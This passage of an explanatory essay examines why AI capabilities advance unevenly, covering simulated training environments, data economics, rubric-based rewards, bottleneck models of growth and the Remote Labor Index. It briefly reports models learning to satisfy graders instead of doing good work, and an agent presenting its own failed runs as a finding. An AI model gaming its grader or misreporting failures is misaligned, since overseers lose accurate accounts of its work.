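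His hammering example is weaker than the argument it supports. The clip comes from a 2017 experiment in which a simulated hand learned an awkward grip by trial and error alone, and a better one with human demonstrations added. The clip shows a robot learning badly inside a simulation rather than a skill failing to carry over to the real world.

His point about people has better evidence. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent helps airline and shop customers. Another AI model normally plays the customer. The researchers had 451 people take that role across 165 tasks and compared them with 31 AI simulators, keeping the agent the same.

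The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave all their details at the start, were rarely unsure, and quietly changed course when the agent made a mistake, whereas real people pushed back. The agent therefore succeeded more often with simulated customers than with real ones. On a 100-point scale of resemblance to real customers, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers, except in the GPT series.

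*Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulations overestimated an AI agent's success on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on the hardest ones, so developers can't correct the estimates by subtracting a fixed amount.

Simulated companies are also simpler than real ones. *WorkWorlds* (2026) notes that two earlier simulations contained only the systems and data needed for the tasks. They had no operating history, and their employees didn't have the different views of the business that real colleagues would.

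But office AI can learn from real users without anyone building and maintaining thousands of robots. Barber and Denain give the example of Cursor, which makes coding tools and can turn its users' data into training tasks. So learning on the job is a more practical alternative to simulation for office work than for hammering.

### How much usable data a task produces

Three economists at MIT, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, explain uneven progress by differences in data. In the simplest version of their model, each task has its own stock of data, which grows whenever someone or something does the task. The productivity of AI at task *i* is:

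*ψ*ᵢ = *f*ᵢ × (*D*ᵢ)^*η*

Here *D*ᵢ is the amount of data for the task, and *f*ᵢ measures how well the task turns data into productivity. The exponent *η* lies between 0 and 1, so each extra piece of data helps less than the one before. With *η* at 0.2, a value the economists use in their simulations, 100 times as much data makes AI only about 2.5 times as productive. Firms automate a task once using AI costs less than paying a worker.

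The economists suggest that easily checked tasks may produce usable data faster, which would give them a higher *f*. Tasks that take many steps and give little feedback would have a low *f*.

Data from one task can also help AI with another. The economists consider an economy with a core of data-rich work, such as software, and a periphery containing everything else. As AI does more of the core work, it generates more data, which makes it better at that work. If little of that data helps elsewhere, automation of the periphery is delayed. Stronger feedback within the core can lengthen the delay, because investment goes where AI is already most productive.

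In their model, automation eventually reaches every task if data can spread between all of them, even indirectly, but the last tasks can take a very long time. The share of tasks done by people eventually shrinks in proportion to *t*^(−*η*/(1−*η*)), where *t* is time, if data doesn't spread, the stock of equipment is fixed, and tasks aren't too easy to substitute for one another. With *η* at 0.2, the share halves each time *t* grows 16-fold, so if people still did 10% of tasks after 10 years, they would do 5% after 160 years.

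That slow finish depends on the assumption that the stock of equipment is fixed. In a version of the model where all tasks are alike and investment can add equipment, the economy becomes fully automated in a finite time. The economists' model is a way to reason about data and doesn't estimate how long any real task will take. They call one of their assumptions, which links an AI model's errors to its economic productivity, "substantial".

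Self-driving fits the theory poorly, because cars collect data whenever they drive, yet it was the slowest skill to improve in METR's comparison. A low *f* for driving would explain this, but the model is hard to test if *f* can be adjusted to fit any result. AlphaZero is the opposite problem, because it produced its own data through practice and didn't need a large supply from people.

### Slow and noisy feedback

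Some work takes a long time to judge. Wei's example is a diet of bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in a moment but which would take years to test on a general population. Similarly, in management, a reorganisation may take a year to affect a firm's profits, and by then prices, staff and competitors have changed too.

Feedback can be noisy as well as slow. Suppose a better sales pitch raises the share of calls that end in a sale from 20% to 22%. A firm would need roughly 6,500 calls with each pitch to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual statistical standard. If a sale takes three months to close, the firm would wait three months for the result even if it made all 13,000 calls at once. Twenty rounds of improvement, each building on the last, would take five years, whereas a programmer can run a test, fix the code and run it again within a minute.

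This explanation is plausible but has little direct evidence, because nobody has a good measure of how fast AI is improving at management or sales. The theory behind training at least supports the distinction. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that when people score the answers, the main difficulty is inferring real quality from noisy preferences. Automatic checks are less noisy, and the difficulty with them is that successes may be rare.

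People become good managers despite slow and ambiguous feedback, so such feedback can't make learning impossible. But it is a bigger problem for a learner that needs many more examples than a person does. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised this with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (February 2026), asking why a system that learned as people do would need specially built environments to learn Excel or PowerPoint.

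Amodei agreed that models need far more text than people do and called this a puzzle, but he guessed that it doesn't matter. He said trained models are very good at adapting to information they receive while working. If he is right, a model could learn much of what it needs to know about a firm's customers by reading past sales records, without first losing thousands of sales.

### Developers' priorities

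Some skills may lag because developers started working on them later. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that mathematics and coding came first, and that demand was growing quickly for office tasks such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. The founder of a company that sells training environments said developers focus "very heavily on what's valuable and what is quantifiable."

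AI developers have an extra reason to work on coding, because better coding models can speed up their own research. Mathematics tasks are cheap to make, but one founder said training on them doesn't carry over as well to other skills. Another interviewee thought demand for them might be shrinking.

Computer use fits this explanation fairly well. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that more than 35 companies had started selling training environments, including copies of websites such as DoorDash. OpenAI bought hundreds of website copies to develop ChatGPT Agent, which operates websites for its users. A late start would also explain why computer use lagged behind software in METR's comparison but improved at a similar rate, though clumsy tools may also have contributed.

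The objection is that developers' priorities depend partly on the other causes. Legal work is valuable too, so developers would probably train on more of it if they could score it as easily as code. Priorities best explain the order in which developers work on skills they already know how to train, such as why they worked on coding before spreadsheets.

### Training on work with no automatic check

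One way to train models on a skill that has no automatic check, such as writing a good legal memo, is to score their work with a rubric, or list of criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) gives each criterion a weight and uses the total as the reward. A memo might earn three points for finding the right law, two for answering the other side's best argument and one for plain language. A memo that met only the first and last criteria would score four out of six. The usual right-or-wrong reward is equivalent to a rubric with a single criterion.

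*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of this research, describes an experiment that used rubrics for open-ended questions and automatic checks for problems with definite answers. This worked better than either method alone. Another project used rubrics to penalise bad reasoning that happened to reach the right mathematical answer, which an automatic check would have accepted.

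Developers already use model graders. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on the AI model of that name, describes a grader that compares each open-ended answer with a fixed reference answer and estimates which is better. That estimate becomes the reward.

A model may learn to satisfy the grader instead of doing good work. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 rated the customer-service agent more generously than people did, by 18% of the scale for overall quality and 55% for how human it seemed. The automatic check was also a poor guide, because it only tested whether the customer database ended up in the right state, which had little to do with how people rated the service.

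Training in simulated workplaces has also improved models, despite the simulations' flaws. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, built a simulated customer-support organisation with 23 software tools and had experts write the rubrics. Training an open model there raised its success rate on new tasks from 25.37% to 36.76%, and its scores on three outside benchmarks by 4.5% to 7.4%. *AgentMercury* (2026) generated its business environments automatically, and training in them improved a small model in seven of eight kinds of office work it hadn't practised.

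These encouraging results show that skills can carry over from one artificial workplace to another, but not how well they carry over to a real company. Mehta and colleagues also work for Surge AI, which sells training environments, so independent tests with real customers would be more convincing.

### Do gains in mathematics and code carry over?

Published experiments suggest that training models on mathematics and code only partly carries over to other skills, so developers may still need to train some of those skills directly. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) looked at models trained on mathematics, code or both. On average, they gained 11.08% on mathematics and 5.82% on code, but lost 0.27% on tasks that depend heavily on knowledge.

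Mathematics gains more from training on other subjects than they gain from training on mathematics. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that mathematics, code and science all benefited from training on other subjects, while logic puzzles and work with tables improved mainly through direct practice. The paper attributes this to models having already absorbed a great deal of mathematics, code and science from text, which almost any reasoning practice can bring out. *When Domains Interact* (2026) similarly found that mathematics gained from every kind of training, while logic and puzzles hardly gained at all from training on other subjects.

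But studies disagree on the details. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that mathematics training helped with puzzles but often made coding worse. *Breaking Barriers* found that mathematics and code helped each other. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a study of two open models trained on 48,000 mathematics problems, argues that such conflicting results can be reconciled, but calls the extent of transfer still "actively debated".

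Amodei is more optimistic. He told Patel that Anthropic already sees "substantial generalization" from tasks that can be checked to tasks that can't. He compares reinforcement learning with the early GPT models, which became much more general when OpenAI trained them on a broad sample of the internet instead of a narrow collection of literary text. He expects reinforcement learning to generalize in the same way as developers train on more kinds of tasks. He has a little doubt about work such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

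Amodei gave no measurements, and his company benefits if people believe him. But the published experiments don't refute him, because they mostly used small models trained on a few subjects, and his argument is about training on a broad range. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, mostly agrees with him, but expects skills to work less well outside the tasks used in training. He adds that work that is hard to check as a whole often has parts that are easy to check. For example, a Mars mission includes many calculations that a computer could verify, although someone would still have to judge the overall plan.

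The best evidence that hard-to-check skills don't have to lag comes from the MIT study, in which Mertens and colleagues found that AI improved at a similar pace across written tasks, most of which had no automatic check. But the study didn't cover negotiating with people or making decisions whose results arrive months later, and the arguments about simulation and slow feedback are strongest for those skills.

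### What more money would fix

A late start is the easiest problem to fix with money. Most training tasks cost between $200 and $2,000 each, according to Barber and Denain, and a copy of a simple website costs about $20,000. Five hundred such copies would cost $10 million, while OpenAI was projected to spend roughly $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. A good copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost about $300,000, which a large developer can still afford.

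Automatic checks are also getting easier to build. *UI-Mate* (2026) generates computer-use tasks automatically and requires each check to return 0 before the work starts and 1 when it is complete. A separate stage then tests whether the check matches the instructions. Quality is harder to ensure. Barber and Denain's interviewees complained about buggy website copies, and one founder said the "number one bottleneck" was maintaining quality while producing more tasks.

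Developers can also pay for more data and less noise by hiring experts and collecting more examples, but some skills may be too specialised to justify the cost. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel describes a biologist who must decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that a model could easily learn this. Patel replies that human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a separate training program for every small part of their jobs. If broad training carried over as well as Amodei expects, the cost of building those programs would mostly disappear.

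Spending more money does less to improve simulated people, since nobody yet knows how to make them realistic enough. Developers can instead pay real people to take part, as Zhou and colleagues did, and run thousands of conversations at once. But paying for more negotiations doesn't make a six-month negotiation finish any sooner.

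## How can one slow skill limit the automation of a whole job or economy?

A skill that AI is slow to learn becomes a bottleneck only if the finished work needs that skill and neither people nor extra work of other kinds can make up for AI's weakness in it. Similarly, a six-month negotiation holds up a project only if the rest of the project has to wait for it. The effect is simple to calculate for one project but harder for an economy, where workers can change tasks and firms can change how they work.

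Economic models of this give very different results, from slightly faster growth over several decades to explosive growth within a few years. Most of the disagreement is over two numbers: how easily more of one task makes up for less of another, and how quickly machines take over the tasks that people still do.

### Steps in a chain

Suppose a project has ten steps, and failing at any of them ruins it. An AI system succeeds 99% of the time at nine of the steps and 50% at the other. If the failures are independent, the system completes 0.99⁹ × 0.5 of its projects, or about 46%. Making the nine good steps perfect would raise that only to 50%, while improving the weak step to 75% would raise it to 69%.

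In the earlier example of orders that need both a translated manual and a checked invoice, the system reaches its limit of 40% only if it also succeeds at the stronger task on every order where it succeeds at the weaker one. If success at one task is unrelated to success at the other, it completes 70% of 40%, or 28%.

These figures assume that no person helps. If a person reliably does the weak step, 91% of the ten-step projects succeed, and AI still does nine of the ten steps. Retrying can also help, since two independent attempts at the weak step would succeed at least once 75% of the time. But the system must be able to detect its failures to retry when needed. In Epoch's office trial, for example, GPT-6 Astra treated its own failed runs as a finding.

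### Amdahl's law

When a person does the slow step, that person's time limits how much faster the work can go. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this argument in 1967 about programs that benefit only partly from running on many processors at once. In Amdahl's law, *p* is the share of the original working time that a faster method applies to, and *s* is how many times faster that part becomes:

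speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If a market report takes an analyst 40 hours and AI can speed up 36 of them, *p* is 90%. Making that part 10 times as fast cuts the total to 7.6 hours, a 5.3-fold gain. Making it 100 times as fast gives a 9.2-fold gain. Even if AI finished its part instantly, the analyst's other four hours would remain, so the gain can't exceed tenfold. If AI could also do two of those hours of work, the limit would double to twentyfold.

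If a slow skill limits analysts to ten times their previous output and clients want only twice as many reports, the firm needs a fifth as many analysts. A slow skill can therefore limit productivity gains without protecting most of the jobs that use it.

The law also applies to calendar time. If a negotiation fills six months of a one-year project, doing everything else instantly makes the project only twice as fast. But a firm can run many negotiations at once, so the number of projects it finishes each year could rise by much more.

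### O-ring production

Amdahl's law is about time, but a badly done step can also lower the quality of the whole result. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a theory of production in which the quality levels of the tasks are multiplied together, so one badly done task reduces the value of all the others. He named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

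When the quality of each task multiplies the value of the whole product, automating most tasks can make workers' skill at the rest more valuable. Suppose a product needs ten tasks and people do each at 90% of perfect quality. The product is then worth 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of its full value. If AI takes over nine tasks and does them at 99%, the value rises to 82%. Improving the remaining human task from 90% to 95% now adds 4.6 percentage points of value, compared with 1.9 points before, so the employer has more reason to pay for someone good at it.

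Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that workers have a fixed amount of time and can spend more of it on the tasks that machines leave to them. Suppose a worker has two tasks, the quality of each equals the share of the day spent on it, and output is the product of the two qualities. Splitting the day evenly gives 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. A machine that does one task at a quality of 0.4 is worse at it than the worker, but it lets the worker spend all day on the other task, which raises output to 0.4 × 1, or 0.4. A firm that compared the machine with the worker one task at a time would reject it, even though it would increase output.

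Gans and Goldfarb conclude that partial automation can raise pay because it makes the remaining bottleneck tasks more valuable. The higher pay depends on AI not learning those tasks too. Gans and Goldfarb also find that a firm may need to automate several tasks together for the change to be worthwhile, so adoption can come in jumps even if the technology improves smoothly.

### Elasticity of substitution

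Economists use a more general formula, which covers everything from tasks that replace one another easily to tasks that are useless apart. It contains the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, a number for how easily more of one input makes up for less of another:

*Y* = (Σ *α*ᵢ × *Y*ᵢ^((*σ*−1)/*σ*))^(*σ*/(*σ*−1))

Here *Y* is total output, *Y*ᵢ is how much of task *i* gets done, and *α*ᵢ is that task's weight. The elasticity is the same for every pair of tasks, so economists call this a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function.

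If two tasks have equal weights and *σ* is 0.5, the formula becomes *Y* = 1 / (0.5/*Y*₁ + 0.5/*Y*₂), which has the same form as Amdahl's law. If AI raises the first task from one unit to 1,000 while the second stays at one, output rises from 1 to just under 2, and further progress on the first task can't raise it above 2. If *σ* is 1, the formula becomes *Y* = √(*Y*₁ × *Y*₂). The same improvement then raises output about 32-fold, and further progress on the first task raises it without limit.

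O-ring production also multiplies its tasks together, but a weak task limits output because the quality of the other tasks can't rise above 100% to make up for it. The amount of a task, by contrast, can keep growing.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti derive a rule from the formula. If AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of the economy, and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1−*σ*)). The table applies the rule to several values of *s*.

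| Work that AI does without limit | *σ* = 0.3 | *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 0.75 | *σ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of the economy) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times | No limit |
| All cognitive work (a third) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times | No limit |
| Half of all tasks | 1.35 times | 2 times | 8 times | No limit |
| 95% of all tasks | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times | No limit |

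The row for cognitive work covers anything a remote worker could do on a computer. Jones and Tonetti assume this work earns half of all labour income. Making all of it infinitely productive would raise output by less than a fifth at their preferred elasticity of 0.3, but would more than triple output at 0.75.

### Evidence on the elasticity

Jones and Tonetti base their choice of 0.3 for the elasticity between tasks partly on studies of how well machines and buildings substitute for workers. One review of many studies argues for an average of 0.3, while two recent papers estimate 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these figures as upper limits because the estimates also include the effect of firms giving machines new tasks, which makes substitution look easier.

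They also point to computers. If computing power could easily replace other inputs, businesses would spend a growing share of their income on it as it became more abundant. In US business, the share of income going to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the late-1990s technology boom, then fell to 3.0%, although computing power grew enormously. Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), says that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive.

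This is good evidence that the elasticity has been below one, but weaker evidence that it is 0.3, and the table shows how much the exact value matters. The estimates also compare very broad categories, such as all equipment with all labour. A forecast about remote work depends on narrower comparisons, such as how well abundant analysis makes up for a shortage of client meetings.

The computers in these data also did little without a person operating them. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. An AI agent that can make that decision removes a weak link that faster computers left in place. Past computing is therefore better evidence about the limits of improving one task than about what happens when machines take over many tasks.

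### Baumol's cost disease and slow growth

A weak link matters more as everything around it improves. The economist William Baumol illustrated this in the 1960s with musicians. A string quartet needs as many players as it did two centuries ago, but their wages must keep up with those in industries that have become more productive. Concerts therefore become more expensive compared with manufactured goods, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease.

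A slow skill also slows growth. Suppose an economy has two equally important tasks, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them. Machines improve at one task by 20% a year, people improve at the other by 1%, and nobody changes tasks. The economy grows by almost 10% in the first year, 3.5% in the eleventh and 1.5% in the twenty-first. Growth slows because the fast task becomes so cheap that it makes up only a small part of the economy, even though machines keep improving at it by 20% a year.

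Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this argument to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). In their model, tasks that are hard to improve can hold growth down even as machines do a growing share of the others. They also found that growth could explode if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas.

To try to put dates on these possibilities, Jones and Tonetti first estimate how automation affected past US growth. In the business sector, machines improved at their tasks by at least 3.6 percentage points a year more than people improved at theirs. But much of the benefit came from giving machines more tasks. They estimate that if businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, at least 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened.

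To make those estimates, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge when machines took them over. By its count, machines did a third of business tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If automation actually moved at half the pace ChatGPT reported, the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic" and their numbers preliminary.

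They then simulate the future in two ways, with an elasticity of 0.3 in both:

- **AI continues the pattern of US business since 1950.** Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be if growth stayed constant.
- **Machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry.** Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

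No real economy can have infinite income, so the second simulation must break down before that date. Still, weak links in that simulation delay an explosion for decades but don't prevent it. In the first simulation, growth looks the same for the next 75 years whether machines eventually take over everything or people keep 3% of tasks forever, so someone who observed slow growth in 2050 could not tell which future was coming.

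Weak links don't delay every effect of AI. Jones warns that they may even make some risks arrive sooner, because one superhuman skill could be enough for an attacker to hack the financial system.

### Can automation outrun its bottlenecks?

Critics of the slow forecasts mostly accept that weak links exist. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links as a constraint. The blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in what it gives as Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario. The main reason for the difference is that the post predicts earlier automation.

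Jones and Tonetti's own equations show why the timing matters so much. Each time machines take over a task, people can concentrate on those that remain, and there is one less weak link. As long as machines earn a steady share of income, income per person grows each year by roughly:

people's own improvement + *x* / (1 − *σ*)

Here *x* is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. With *σ* at 0.3 and people improving by 0.5% a year, growth is about 2.9% a year if *x* is 1.7%, the historical figure for business, and about 6.2% if *x* is 4%, the figure for the computer industry. If AI took over half of the remaining human tasks in five years, *x* would be about 14%, and growth would be about 20% a year despite the weak links.

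That pace would require enough computers and equipment to do the newly automated tasks, and useful work elsewhere for displaced workers. It would also end when AI ran out of tasks it could learn. If people always had to do 5% of tasks, growth would eventually fall back to the rate at which they got better at those tasks. *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* likewise argues that bottlenecks determine the long-run growth rate, but that growth above 10% a year could last for years or decades before then.

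*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which AI improves the research that produces better AI, while higher output pays for more research. In their summary for general readers, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, they calculate that automating 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough to make growth explosive, and that automating 8% would double the long-run growth rate.

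The contrast with Jones and Tonetti is smaller than it looks. The 13% figure is based on an elasticity of one, which rules out weak links. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this and consider bottlenecks important. When the model includes bottlenecks, each additional AI worker helps less than the last, but they show that automating new tasks fast enough can offset this. Their most dramatic scenario, an explosion within six years of fully automating software research, also leaves out bottlenecks. Whether experiments would slow AI research is a separate question.

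The two sides agree more about what would happen if no weak links remained. In a review of this literature, Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically even without automated research, because machines could then make more machines. The two sides disagree about how long the last few tasks will take to automate, and economic theory alone can't settle that.

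### Moving workers, redesigning work and dropping tasks

Most of the figures in the table above assume that displaced workers do nothing useful afterwards, which is too pessimistic. Suppose AI does all cognitive work and the people who used to do it move to the remaining human tasks, doubling the labour in those tasks. If they are as good at those tasks as the people already doing them, the same formula gives a 48% increase in output instead of 19%.

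Workers freed by automation help most with a task that AI is slow to master when it is close to their old work, and least when it takes years of training or a rare talent. A programmer who no longer writes code can spend the day talking to customers, but a displaced accountant can't rewire a building next month. How much a slow AI skill matters therefore depends partly on how scarce the skill is among people.

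Firms can also redesign work so that it needs less of the missing skill. An employer whose AI agent reads handwritten forms badly can ask customers to type. In the ten-step example, removing the weak step would raise the success rate from 46% to 91%, even if the AI didn't improve. Jones and Tonetti's model excludes this option. Every task in it is essential and the list of tasks never changes, so firms can find new ways to do a task but can't stop doing it.

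History suggests that redesign can be very slow. Feigenbaum and Gross, in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, studied AT&T, the dominant American telephone company of the twentieth century. Its operators, who at one time made up more than half of its workforce, connected calls by hand. Inventors had built machines to do this in the 1880s, but AT&T began to replace its operators only in the late 1910s and did not finish until late in the century.

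The operators' work was tied to nearly every other activity in the company, so AT&T had to change those activities too. At first, automatic switching also paid off only in larger markets. The machines could already connect calls, so the delay didn't come from a missing skill. If AI adoption follows this pattern, people could keep doing a job for years after AI had learned every skill in it.

Unlike a telephone switch, which needed new equipment in each exchange, an AI agent may often be able to use the software and instructions that a firm already has. But while its skills remain uneven, firms will have to redesign some of their work to benefit from it.

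### Bottleneck and supplementary work

Some slow tasks may never hold the economy back. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) separates bottleneck work from supplementary work. Work is a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing unless the amount of that work grows or its value rises without limit. It is supplementary if the economy can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price stays reasonable.

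Restrepo suggests that bottlenecks may include producing energy, delivering goods, advancing science and keeping order, while the arts, hospitality, design and customer support may be supplementary. If AI never learned to run a good restaurant, people would still run restaurants, and the economy could still produce more energy or medicine.

Some of Restrepo's examples are debatable. He lists judicial work as supplementary, but firms that sign ten times as many contracts might need courts to settle ten times as many disputes. He accepts that which tasks count as supplementary will depend on what people want and what alternatives they have. The distinction is also about the long run, so a task that is supplementary over a century could still hold up a firm for ten years.

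Restrepo's main result is that machines eventually take over all bottleneck work, though people may keep some of the supplementary work. Computing power keeps growing while the number of people doesn't, so if any bottleneck were left entirely to people, more and more of that computing power would add nothing useful. The result assumes that AI can do every kind of work with some finite amount of computing. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) drops that assumption for some physical tasks, and people then keep doing those tasks.

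The model's transition period is more relevant to today's uneven skills. If computing power is the limit during that period, AI takes over tasks gradually. If the limit is what AI knows how to do, firms adopt each new skill as soon as it arrives, and wages jump. People whose tasks AI can't yet do may earn a large premium, as in Gans and Goldfarb's model, but they lose it when AI learns the last of those tasks, because they have nothing better to move to. High pay for a human skill therefore suggests that the skill is scarce today, but doesn't guarantee that it will stay scarce.

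### Is human checking the last weak link?

When AI can do most of a job, the slow part may be making sure that it did the job properly. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that human checking will become the main limit on growth. They compare the cost of automating a task, which falls as computing gets cheaper, with the cost of verifying the result, which depends on people's limited time and experience. This gives four kinds of work:

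| | People can afford to check it | People can't afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Firms can automate safely | Firms can automate, but at growing risk |
| **Hard to automate** | Skilled people do the work | People do the work and rely on judgment |

Catalini and colleagues worry about the gap in the top right. Suppose AI can write the 40-hour market report instantly, but an analyst needs eight hours to check it. By Amdahl's law, the firm can produce checked reports at most five times as fast, however good the AI becomes. It could gain more by publishing reports unchecked. Catalini and colleagues expect many firms to do this, because the firm keeps the profit while others bear much of the harm from mistakes.

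This prediction complicates the idea that checking is a bottleneck, because firms can skip it. They can sell a report that nobody has read, although they couldn't ship a car without an engine. If firms skip the checks, automation continues at full speed and the harm appears later as bad decisions and hidden errors. Checking then limits how much useful work AI does, but not its total output.

Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI can create false confidence. Two checkers that each miss 10% of errors will together miss only 1% if their mistakes are independent, but still 10% if they have the same blind spots. Catalini and colleagues also fear that firms will hire fewer beginners as AI takes over routine work, leaving fewer experienced people to check AI's work later.

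Their argument is theoretical, and it probably underestimates how much the effort of checking can be reduced. Lean, for example, can check every step of a proof that is too long for a person to read. Firms can also check a sample of the work, or only the decisions that matter most. The case for a lasting bottleneck is much stronger where none of these methods works, as with a strategy that takes years to succeed or fail, and AI is also hard to train for that kind of work.

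### Measuring whether a slow skill binds

Test scores can show that AI is weak at a skill, but it takes data about a job to show that the skill limits it. The most direct test is to change one part of the work and count what gets finished. If a software firm writes code twice as fast but ships no more products, while hiring one more reviewer lets it ship 20% more, then review is the bottleneck. If faster coding does raise output, review isn't the bottleneck yet, even if AI is bad at it.

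Time records are the next best option. They need to cover all the hours people still work once AI is in use, including time spent writing instructions, checking output and repairing mistakes. In the market-report example, those hours determine whether the gain is tenfold or fivefold. Researchers would also need to record which tasks people stopped doing, because a step that a firm can drop was never much of a bottleneck.

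Many studies instead score each task in an occupation for its exposure to AI and add up the scores. Gans and Goldfarb show that these totals overstate how many workers AI will displace when the tasks depend on one another. Two occupations could both have 90% of their tasks exposed, but the remaining 10% might be a dispensable weekly meeting in one and the signature that makes a document legally valid in the other.

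Spending and wages give some evidence of whether a human skill is a weak link in a whole economy. If it is, its share of total spending should grow as AI makes everything else cheaper, and wages for people who have it should rise. Spending alone can mislead, because a new fashion for live concerts would also raise musicians' wages and their share of spending. Economists would need to see the share rise most in the kinds of work where AI had cut other costs most.

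The hardest number to find is *x*, the pace at which machines take over the tasks that people still do. Jones and Tonetti had to ask a chatbot for an estimate. Following the same jobs year after year and recording which tasks still needed a person would give a better one. It would also show whether the last tasks were being automated more slowly than the first.

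## How much remote work can AI complete, and what stops the rest?

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) is the nearest thing to such a record for remote work. Its researchers give each new AI model the same 240 freelance projects and count how many of the results a client would accept. The best AI agent completed 2.5% of the projects in October 2025 and about 16% in July 2026. Epoch AI tried newer models on its own office work in November, and none met its standard for employees. Yet models have matched professionals on GDPval, OpenAI's large collection of realistic office tasks.

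These results conflict less than they seem to, because the tests cover different kinds of work. AI does best when the work is mostly text or code and someone has already defined the task. It usually fails when it has to look at what it has made, operate professional software, decide what matters, or notice that something has gone wrong.

### How the Remote Labor Index works

To build the test in *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 550 finished projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and added a few dozen from elsewhere. After checking and cleaning, 240 remained. Each project consists of the client's brief, the files needed to do the work, and the result that a professional produced.

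The professionals also reported how long each project took and what it cost. The average was 28.9 hours and $633, but a few very large projects raise those averages. The medians were 11.5 hours and $200.

The projects come from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, including architecture, product design, video, audio, game development and data analysis. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, such as local photography, and work whose results take time to appear, such as raising a website's search ranking. They also left out tutoring and project management, which require dealing with clients or colleagues, and back-end programming, which graders can't easily inspect in a web browser. Some of these omissions make AI look better and others make it look worse, so the index doesn't measure the share of all remote work that AI can do.

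Three people compare each result with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as meeting the brief at least as well. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could meet every item and still look unprofessional.

The graders agreed 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is easy to reach when nearly all the work is bad. Two graders who each accepted a random 2.5% of it would agree about 95% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI work improves and the decisions get closer. An AI also wouldn't need to score 100% to equal human freelancers, since a second freelancer wouldn't always match the first one either.

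### From 2.5% to 16%

The table shows selected results. The project counts follow from the percentages.

| AI agent | Automation rate | Projects completed, out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.25% | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | 4 |
| Manus (best in October 2025) | 2.5% | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 (best in July 2026) | 15.8% | About 38 |

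In early July, the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported a rate of 16.1% for Fable 5. That figure was provisional because graders could assess only 218 of the 240 projects before the US government restricted access to the model, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. If Fable had failed all 22 remaining projects, its rate would have been 14.6%, still well above every other model's. The Center for AI Safety, which runs the index with the data company Scale AI, now gives a rate of 15.8%.

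The rise is too large to be due to chance. With 240 projects, a measured rate of 15.8% is consistent with a true rate of roughly 12% to 21%, and Manus's 2.5% with roughly 1% to 5%. But a different set of projects could easily have changed the order lower in the table, where GPT-5 completed only two more projects than the systems at the bottom of the original ranking.

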